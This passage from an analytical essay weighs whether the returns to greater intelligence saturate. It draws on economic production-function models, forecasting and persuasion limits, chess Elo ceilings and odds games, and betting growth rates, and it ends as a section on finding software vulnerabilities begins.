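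This weakens the contrast between engineers and executives, though it doesn't refute the claim about prediction. Mathematicians could judge Perelman's proof on its own merits, but nobody could tell in advance whether spending years on Hamilton's approach would succeed. Most professions involve both work that can be checked and long bets of this kind. If Barak and Edelman are right about horizons, AI scientists should be much better at proving and testing things than at guessing which research programme will matter in twenty years, and AI executives should do well at work whose results appear in the quarterly figures.

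Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman, thinks they misapply chaos theory. She argues that systems in which information about the starting state eventually becomes useless stay within bounds, as the weather does, while wealth and technology have kept growing without settling into a fixed range. Barak replies that the growth is predictable and best captured by a fairly simple rule, and that the rest is noise over the long run.

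He may be right about forecasting, but power can also come from a lead that compounds. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 3 per cent a year and the other at 2 per cent, the first will be about 1.6 times as large as the second after fifty years, even if its government never predicted a recession. So a strategist who can secure a small, lasting advantage may do very well without a detailed long-range plan.

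### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different argument for low ceilings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, they argue that people owe their power to knowledge and tools rather than to biology. Human slowness is a serious handicap in chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than copy its moves, but they think it is irrelevant to most other work. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

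In lecture slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives examples of what limits people: in chess it is computation, in medical research it is missing knowledge, and in writing it is the nature of the task itself. A faster machine helps most when the limit is computation, and he concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess".

Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance at forecasting and persuasion is already close to the limit set by irreducible error. They therefore predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The AI Futures Project disputes both predictions.

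Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained people rather than the general public, and they add in brackets "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Taken literally, their prediction covers a trained person working alone, but they mean it most strongly for teams with tools. If an AI system beat every superforecaster individually but lost to a team of them with a spreadsheet, the prediction would fail for individuals and hold for teams.

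They also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. (Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely happen.) This allowance could decide who is right, because if a machine wins arguments mainly by never getting tired of them, one judge might call this superhuman persuasion and another might disregard it. They don't put a number on "meaningfully" either, so two people could look at the same Brier scores and disagree about whether the forecasting prediction had failed.

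The prediction about persuasion depends heavily on its restriction to acts against a person's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an evaluation of language models in which subjects had nothing to lose in some tests and little in others, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the two think such tests are weak evidence of whether a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

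In reply to Barak and Edelman's dog example, a LessWrong reader observes that people are better than other dogs at getting a dog to part with a bone, because they can distract it or offer something it wants more. A good swap is in the dog's interest, so it wouldn't count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, although a trick would. But a persuader who was very good at finding swaps could gain a lot of influence without ever making anyone act against their own interests, a possibility this condition leaves out.

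*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5, repeats both predictions unchanged, but the authors explain that they never thought of irreducible error as a number "fixed for all time". They say it depends on the available data, such as the quality of polling, and on the training that helps people use the data, though strictly speaking only better information can lower it. AI may help improve both the data and the training, so they expect human forecasters to improve along with the machines. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, where a huge amount of computation gives the machine a decisive advantage. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data.

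This is a good answer to the AI Futures Project's argument from falling records, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect records to keep falling. But whether their prediction can be tested depends on what counts as a "simple" tool. A team that may use any AI system can copy the machine's forecasts and never do worse, which would make the prediction true by definition. If the team may use only simple tools, the prediction could be false, and forecasting tournaments can test it.

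### Chollet's ball

In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, made the broader claim that intelligence itself has an upper limit. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. The ratio is, roughly, how efficiently a learner turns experience into skill. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because more polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The economist Noah Smith discussed the claim on his blog Noahpinion, and Asia Times republished the essay.

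Chollet accepts that clever individuals haven't quite reached the bound. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these through external tools.

The strength of the argument depends on how close people already come to learning everything their evidence could teach them. If they learn 90 per cent of it, a perfect learner would get only about 11 per cent more from the same evidence, but if they learn 10 per cent, it would get ten times as much. The passage that Smith quotes gives no estimate, and Yudkowsky, who thinks people waste most of their evidence, would presumably choose the lower figure. A limit on how much can be learned from each piece of evidence also doesn't limit the total, because a machine that learned no more from each page than we do could still read a million times as many pages.

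The last bit of polishing can also be worth a lot. Smith's essay contains a counterexample, though he uses it to make a point about industrial know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. A bathroom mirror, though already very smooth, would be useless for making chips.

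A year before Chollet, Smith had similarly suggested that people might be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith argues that this is because even unlimited computing power can extract only the information that the data contain. He says the same about recommending films, which seems a weaker example because a streaming service can know what millions of viewers enjoyed, and even a thoughtful friend doesn't have that information.

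Smith also gives a reason Chollet may be wrong. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suspects that other subjects, perhaps including economics and politics, have similar regularities, which he calls "cloud laws". These would be too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to a colleague, so teams of people with notebooks and ordinary computers could not find them.

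If he is right, some of the questions Tetlock tells forecasters to skip may have answers. But language is an unusually favourable case, because the models had an enormous amount of text to learn from. A country that holds a general election every four years produces only twenty-five results in a century, and the voters change in the meantime.

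## The view that other inputs run short before intelligence does

People who hold the third view think that in a great deal of valuable work, more intelligence helps until something else runs short, and then helps very little, even if the thinker is still far from perfect. A forecaster with results from only twenty-five elections, for example, needs more results as much as greater intelligence.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

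In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies to intelligence the economic idea of marginal return, meaning what one more unit of an input adds. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

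He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can order materials and direct experiments through a computer. He doubts that it would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that it would add little. He guesses that five factors would limit it:

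- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, since even a huge increase in computing power lets us see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system
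- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments
- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires

Not all of these are inputs that someone could supply. Physicists can get more data by building a bigger accelerator, but nobody can raise the speed of light. In discussing the human constraints, Amodei has in mind an AI system that doesn't want to break laws or hurt people. A system or an owner willing to ignore the rules would escape some of these constraints, so they are better evidence about the pace of medicine than about how much power a ruthless actor could gain.

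Amodei thinks most of these limits loosen over time, though some, such as physical laws, are absolute. AI systems might develop cell experiments that replace slower animal ones, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to make clinical trials cheaper. He therefore expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI systems to find ways around more and more of them later.

### A century of biology in a decade

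Amodei's best-known estimate is that such systems could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He bases this on a guess that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more researchers, and more talented ones, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

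He gives three reasons. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Finally, successful projects often began as cheap sidelines.

These are reasonable clues, but people who make repeated discoveries may also have better laboratories and more assistants. The 25-year delay looks wasteful partly because we now know which bacterial oddity was worth pursuing. A clever machine in 1990 would have had to pick it out from many others.

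Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, though both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration. The difference is that many projects can run side by side, but each still needs a series of experiments that might not fit into a year.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with two months of thinking and four months in the laboratory. It takes five years. A machine that thinks instantly would finish in 40 months, a third less time. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only four rounds, it would finish in 16 months. So Amodei's estimate depends more on how many experiments the machines can skip than on how fast they think.

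### When more intelligence stops adding output

Economists can put the planes and pilots into a formula. A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. One common form is

*Y* = [*aI*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*K*ʳ]^(1/*r*),

where *Y* is output, *I* is intelligence, *K* is everything else, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The number *r*, which is at most 1, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), instead. If it is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of intelligence leads producers to use about 2 per cent more of it relative to *K*. The formula has a "constant elasticity" because this number stays the same whatever amounts they use.

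The inputs are complements, like planes and pilots, when *r* is below 0, and substitutes when *r* is above 0. The table shows how output changes as intelligence grows, with *a* fixed at 0.5 and *K* at 1.

| Intelligence | Output if *r* = −1 | Output if *r* = 0 | Output if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

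With *r* at −1, the formula becomes 2*I*/(*I* + 1). Ten times as much intelligence raises output from 1 to 1.82, and no amount can raise it past 2. When *r* is negative, *I*ʳ shrinks towards zero as *I* grows, which leaves a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) × *K*. When *r* is 0 or more, there is no ceiling, and output keeps growing even though each extra unit of intelligence adds less than the one before. At 0 the formula becomes *I*ᵃ*K*¹⁻ᵃ, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

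A ceiling on output can be high. If *r* is −0.1, the inputs are still complements, but output can rise to 1,024 times its starting value before more intelligence stops helping. So we need to know how strongly intelligence and other inputs complement each other, not just that they do.

In the same formula, with *r* at −1 and intelligence at 10, an extra 1 per cent of *K* raises output by about 0.9 per cent, while an extra 1 per cent of intelligence raises it by about 0.09 per cent. So when intelligence is abundant, whoever owns the laboratories, power stations or chip factories may have more influence than whoever owns the cleverest machine.

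### The Brookings model

Kording and Marinescu's working paper for the Brookings Institution, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), applies this kind of function to the whole economy. It divides production into an intelligence sector, for work that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, for everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though both require thought. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and workers move to whichever sector pays better.

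Kording and Marinescu compare the physical sector to an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence can make the shovel less wasteful, but once the excavator digs as well as its engine and steel allow, a cleverer driver can't move more earth.

They assume an elasticity of 0.6 between the two sectors, which puts *r* at about −0.67. Output then levels off however fast AI grows, as long as the physical inputs stay the same. In one simulation, the stock of AI doubles every six months and AI takes over all the intelligence work within five years, and wages rise quickly and then level off. With an elasticity of 1.33, more AI can keep raising output and wages indefinitely, although in their simulation wages fall for a while before automation is complete.

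Even in their baseline, unlimited AI would roughly triple output after machines had taken over all the intelligence work. That figure is only a rough guide, because they chose some of the baseline numbers, including the weight on the physical sector, for illustration.

They also had no direct measurement of the elasticity between the sectors, so they borrowed the figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The comparison is loose, since factory workers do physical as well as mental work.

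Proponents of this view cite as evidence of saturation that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. A Danish study found that workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. Both findings are consistent with a ceiling on the returns to intelligence, but they are also consistent with slow adoption, and early chatbots may not have been very good. Better evidence would show the gains shrinking as AI improved and everything else stayed the same.

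### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, tries to quantify Amodei's question for research. He treats research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and a team with a fixed budget uses whichever is cheaper for each. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter that has the same role as *r*.

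Jones often sets this parameter to −1. A research project then behaves like a series of jobs whose times add up. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending and, in this case, a third of the time.

If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the work takes a third less time. The team can also spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as much human labour and speeds up the remaining tasks by the same factor. Progress is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast, which is the limit however much those machines improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and telescopes, centrifuges and buildings stay the same, the limit is 1.44 times.

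It helps much more if machines also take over tasks that people do now. The next table again assumes that the machines are infinitely good at everything they do.

| Share of researchers' present tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Machines must take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks to produce a tenfold speed-up, however capable the machines are. They need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if they take over 60 per cent of the tasks, and about ten times as productive if they take over 80 per cent. Amodei also estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up for biology. He avoids Jones's bottleneck by assuming that AI will do or direct nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and controlling laboratory robots.

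Jones's limits could be too high. They describe the initial speed-up, which may fade if discoveries become harder to make. In the model, a team can also speed up any remaining task by spending more on it, but extra money doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Jones adds that industries that improve slowly also hold back growth in the wider economy.

Even so, a modest acceleration in growth could make people much better off in the long run. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year with growth of 2.6 per cent. After 150 years, people would be about 15 times as well off at the slower rate and about 47 times as well off at the faster one.

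### Whether intelligence can create substitutes

Both models show what follows if the bottlenecks stay as they are. Amodei would reply that intelligence can change them, even if the elasticity stays constant.

Intelligence could increase the supply of the scarce input. Suppose *r* stays at −1, but clever machines help build more laboratories and factories, so that *K* grows with the square root of *I*. When intelligence reaches 100, *K* is 10 and output is about 18 instead of 1.98. Output no longer has a ceiling, although intelligence and *K* are as complementary as before.

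Better technology could also shrink the part of the work that needs the scarce input. In the model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks remain complements, but the share that only humans can do falls as the technology improves. In Jones's example with infinitely good machines, halving the share of tasks left to people makes progress four times as fast. But the 2026 model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it shows only how a shortage of human labour could fade.

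The elasticity might rise if new methods let computation replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, but they note that physical inputs improve much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of having AI do a given task was recently halving about every six months.

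Both sides cite AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can solve important biological problems far better than people can. Jones replies that it hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much. AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work to measure the protein structures it learned from.

Other substitutes will probably need some of the input they replace. A cell experiment can stand in for patients only after someone has compared its predictions with what happened to real patients. This seems to me a good reason to expect bottlenecks to last for some time even with very intelligent machines, but not to think they are permanent.

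### Evidence about the elasticity

The share of research spending on each input doesn't show how easily one input can replace another. Jones puts labour's share at about two-thirds, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) at about 70 per cent. The latter assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a thousand times as much cognitive labour multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, and more labour would raise it further. If Jones's substitution parameter is −1, unlimited labour with unchanged equipment could make research at most three times as fast, because the third of the time that depends on equipment would remain. Nearly all of the difference between these results comes from the assumed elasticity.

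Jones has some evidence for his choice. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it was below 0 in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they estimated it by comparing the people in research teams. Their result suggests that weak members hold a project back more than strong ones push it forward, but it doesn't show how well thinking can replace experiments.

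He also points out that one calculation for a large statistical study would take him a lifetime by hand, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't advanced nearly as fast. This is decent evidence that arithmetic can't replace the other work in economics. General intelligence might do better, since it could also choose the question and design the study.

For AI research, the scarce input might be computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other.

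But the leading AI models were growing, so an experiment near the size of the best models became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of about zero. In that case, more researchers without more large experiments would achieve nothing. The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024.

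Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe mixed evidence on whether computing power would limit progress. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and better methods might extend this, but nobody knows how far. AI companies know how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring them to report it.

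## What a skill score says about power

We can measure intelligence only through scores on particular tasks, whereas the economic models above treat it as a quantity that can grow tenfold or a thousandfold. A score can rise for years while the power of whoever earns it hardly changes. Chess is a good example because players have had ratings for decades and the best programs overtook the best humans long ago.

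### The Elo formula

Chess ratings use a system that Arpad Elo proposed. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the formula predicts an average score for the stronger player of

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a player rated 3000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1500.

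A rating also depends on the pool of players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a chess program that played masters and grandmasters while giving them a large head start. Its results in fast games gave it a rating of about 2582 on the scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), 2860 on the website Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. All three ratings came from the same games, and only the list of opponents' ratings used to calculate them differed.

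The formula can't produce a finite rating from a perfect score, because no finite rating lead predicts one. ChessBase's *MinStrength* gives the example of Bobby Fischer, who won all six games of a match against Bent Larsen. His performance rating was infinite, as it would have been if he had played and won only the first game.

Draws compress the rating scale near the top. In 2017 AlphaZero, a self-taught program from DeepMind, played 100 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan notes in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) that the formula converts this score of 64 per cent into a lead of only 100 points. A program that never lost but drew nine games in ten would lead by 35 points. AlphaGo Zero's Go rating was more than 1,500 points above the best humans, while AlphaZero's chess rating was less than 700 above them.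 Because draws are very rare in Go, these gaps don't show that DeepMind's programs were twice as far beyond people at Go as at chess.

### The rating of perfect chess

A chess rating has a ceiling because a player who makes no mistakes can't improve, and a strong opponent will still draw some games against them. Regan has tried to estimate this ceiling in two ways.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) presents a way to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A computer calculates how much worse each move is than the best one available. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012), the average error falls from 0.088 for players rated 2200 to 0.057 for those rated 2700, measured in scaled fractions of a pawn. If the trend continues in a straight line, the error reaches zero at a rating of 3571.

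Suppose a grandmaster rated 2800 draws one game in fifty against some opponent and loses the rest. The grandmaster scores 1 per cent, which under the Elo formula puts the opponent about 800 points higher, at 3600. If even a perfect player would concede that one draw in fifty, then perfect play can't be rated above about 3600.

By 2025 Regan had widened the range to between 3500 and 4000. In the seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), he argues that a recent version of Stockfish could plausibly score at least 25 per cent against any opponent if it varied its moves a little, which would put the ceiling no higher than the 3800s. The trend lines in the notes are shaky. One, based on games from late 2024, reaches zero error at a rating of 3193, while another, based on how often players choose the computer's top-ranked move, reaches 100 per cent above 5000.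 Regan warns that his computer analysis plays at only about 3100 to 3200, so it can't reliably measure errors much above that level.

Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, pointed out that perfect play, in the sense of avoiding every mistake, may not earn the highest possible rating. As in noughts and crosses, some safe moves set the opponent more traps than others. Regan responds by asking how Stockfish would do against every possible strategy, including one designed to confuse it. But the player who does best against Stockfish might not do best against people, so a program near the ceiling in ordinary chess may still have a lot of room to improve against humans.

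### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question whether self-improving AI systems would set off an intelligence explosion. In a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades and that chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the best programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine's rate of improvement would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. After a time *T*, its intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

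Some readers objected that the straight line came from Felten's choice of scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agrees that another scale, which he calls "ExpElo", would make exactly the same predictions. ExpElo uses the ratio between two ratings instead of the difference. Programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which multiplies an ExpElo rating by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33. On that scale, the same progress is exponential growth of about 33 per cent a year.

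Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes evenly at 200 points. This is a weak reason, since officials wanted a convenient way to sort players and didn't need to measure what extra skill is worth. Another reader argued that any numerical scale is arbitrary because games show only who is better than whom. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", but said other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images a program mislabels.

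Felten disagreed with other readers who thought AlphaZero had changed everything. He expected chess programs' progress to level off on either scale within a few years, because AlphaZero was already at about 3500 and Regan had estimated perfect play at 3600. That ceiling now looks too low, because Regan's 2025 argument implies a rating in the 3600s for Stockfish. But part of the rise may come from differences between rating lists. In 2017, one list rated Stockfish at 3226 and another rated a version of it above 3400.

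One reader asked Felten whether machines that could no longer get better at chess might still multiply. Felten answered that however many near-perfect chess machines we made, they would make very little difference to human life. The reader replied that stock-picking machines would be different. Both seem right. The main weakness of arguing from chess is that a small gain in a task that brings money or influence could matter more than a huge gain in chess, even if the returns to computing power diminish in every task. Felten's evidence does count against the assumption that faster machines must improve themselves explosively. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad also considers that assumption poorly supported.

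### How much a machine can give away

Odds games give a more concrete measure of skill. The stronger side starts without one of its pieces, so the result shows how much missing material its skill can make up for. Since 2024 the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, have run versions of it that play odds games against strong humans.

| Date | Missing piece | Speed | Opponent | Score (machine first) |
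|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | Fast | David Navara | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Fast | Awonder Liang | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | Classical | 17 players, average about 2166 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen, for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

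The first two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and the third comes from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported Nakamura's games in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player to win a $300 prize for finishing ahead at queen-for-knight odds, though several other grandmasters tried.

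Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but the machine lost heavily to Navara and beat Liang nine months later. In between, the volunteers replaced its ordinary neural network with one trained for odds games. So a program can still become much better at beating people from a disadvantaged start when it has little room to improve at ordinary chess.

More computing power alone can lower a chess program's win rate. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested a program that started without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the usual search method, it won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800, and only 25 per cent at 20,000. The usual method looks for the best replies to each move, so deeper search makes its play more like ordinary top-level chess, which works less well in odds games. Joshi's version stops refining the opponent's replies after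 a set number of positions, so the simulated opponent keeps making human-like mistakes while the program's own moves improve. It won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three settings.

Extra thinking time also helps the human players a lot. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman compares rook-odds games at two speeds. The machine performed at 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters and at 2321 in classical games against the weaker players in Jerusalem. The classical players had about 24 times as long to think over a sixty-move game, and that extra time was worth almost 600 Elo points to them. Kaufman estimates that at classical speed a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. These figures are rough because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger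 than their ratings suggested.

In Go, the weaker player can start with a handicap of extra stones on the board. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. Live in the Future puts that head start at 18 to 18.5 points of territory, about a twentieth of the board. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*.

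Elo points measure how reliably one side wins, which can be very different from how large a disadvantage it can overcome. If KataGo's lead over humans is similar to AlphaGo Zero's 1,500 points, the Elo formula gives a human about one win in 5,600 even games. A head start of a twentieth of the board, along with more time, was enough to reverse the result, though three games are too few to establish the size of a fair handicap. In chess, AlphaZero's lead over humans was less than half as large in Elo points, but Leela can give one of the world's best blitz players a rook.

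### What a small edge earns

In betting, the link between accuracy and money is easier to work out. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if some event happens and costs 50 cents, but a bettor knows that the true probability is 0.60. With a price of *m* and a true probability of *p*, wealth grows fastest in the long run if the bettor stakes a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of it each time, which is 20 per cent here. A win then multiplies total wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The average growth rate is

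0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020,

or about 2.0 per cent per bet. If the true probability is only 0.52, the best stake is 4 per cent and wealth grows by about 0.08 per cent per bet. The edge is a fifth as large, but the growth rate is only about a twenty-fifth, because at a price of 0.50 it is roughly 2(*p* − *m*)² for a small edge. That is twice the bettor's advantage over the market in Brier score.

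After 100 bets, the first bettor would typically have about 7.5 times the starting money and the second about 1.08 times. After 1,000 bets, $35 would become about $19 billion for the first bettor and $78 for the second.

This assumes the bettor knows the true probability. Someone who believes it is 0.60 when it is 0.52 will also stake 20 per cent each time, and lose about 1.2 per cent per bet on average despite being right that the contract is too cheap.

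In practice, the first bettor would run out of contracts to buy long before reaching $19 billion. CryptoNewz (2026) reports that five-minute markets on cryptocurrency prices typically have only $5,000 to $15,000 available on each side. One automated trader earned nearly $150,000 from 8,894 trades in short-term markets like these, or about $17 a trade, with a margin of about 1.5 to 3 per cent. It needed no forecasting skill, because it bought "yes" and "no" contracts together when the pair cost less than the dollar that one of them was sure to pay.

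Suppose the market lets our two bettors stake at most $1,000 at a time. The better forecaster then expects to make $200 per bet, five times the other's $40. Without the limit, the better forecaster's money would grow about 250 million times as much as the other's over 1,000 bets.

A case from Kalshi, an American prediction market, shows both the compounding and the cap. Theo Summer, a cofounder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That would take about 540 bets at full stakes with the first bettor's edge and nearly 14,000 with the second's. Astral Codex Ten reports that Summer, asked whether he could multiply his money by 100,000 again, to $200 billion, said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. People with similar systems were also starting to compete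 with him.

This single success is weak evidence about what AI forecasters can earn in general. Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme result from a large group. At fair prices and without fees, an unskilled gambler has at most about 1 chance in 55,000 of turning $35 into $1.94 million. If a million people tried, about 18 might manage it by luck. Few people bet that recklessly, so skill probably played a large part, but the typical result will be much smaller. FutureSearch, a rival company, made 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September, even though it placed above Preseen in a forecasting tournament that summer.

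Trading profits also reflect things other than accuracy. In an analysis of 72.1 million trades on Kalshi, jonbecker found that traders who offered prices and waited earned 1.12 per cent more than the prices implied, while those who accepted their offers lost the same percentage. The first group profited mostly by selling "yes" contracts to optimists who overpaid, not by making better forecasts.

### Where the same gain matters most

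The value of a higher score depends on how the contest turns scores into rewards. The table shows what 100 extra Elo points would do in five contests, leaving out draws.

| Contest | Chance of success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| One game, 800 points behind | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| One game against an equal | 50% | 64% |
| One game, 800 points ahead | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Winning most of 101 games against an equal | 50% | 99.8% |
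| Winning 100 games in a row, 800 points ahead | 37% | 57% |

In a single game, a gain in skill matters most near the threshold between losing and winning. The queen-for-knight prize had a sharper threshold because it paid only players who finished ahead. Felix Xie, the runner-up, scored 25–32 in the slower games and won nothing, while Xiong scored 20–14 and won $300. By the Elo formula, their results were only about 105 points apart. Most of the other players scored below 30 per cent, and another 100 points would not have been enough for them to finish ahead.

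Even smaller differences in skill matter in a long winner-take-all match. Stockfish beat the program Torch by 276.5 points to 223.5 in a 2025 computer championship final, according to *CCC25 Rapid*. That is a lead of only about 37 Elo points, but a player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game has about a 99 per cent chance of winning most of 500 games. The two programs are practically interchangeable for someone who just wants to find the mistakes in a game.

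Going from 99.0 to 99.4 per cent hardly matters in one game, but it matters much more over the hundred games in the last row, as it would for a smuggler who has to cross a border a hundred times without being caught. Repetition can also turn a small profit into a large one, but only while others keep playing. A grandmaster who keeps losing to Leela can stop playing, and traders who keep losing to a machine can leave the market or buy their own machine.

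## Finding software vulnerabilities

A hospital can't stop using software as easily as a losing trader can leave the market. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Hacking, which often starts with such a flaw, is on both Carlsmith's list and Bostrom's. Of the tasks on those lists, it currently offers some of the best evidence that greater skill keeps bringing gains.

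### How people and machines look for flaws

The oldest method is to read the code. A reader may notice, for example, that a program sets aside room for 100 characters and never checks whether the user has typed more.

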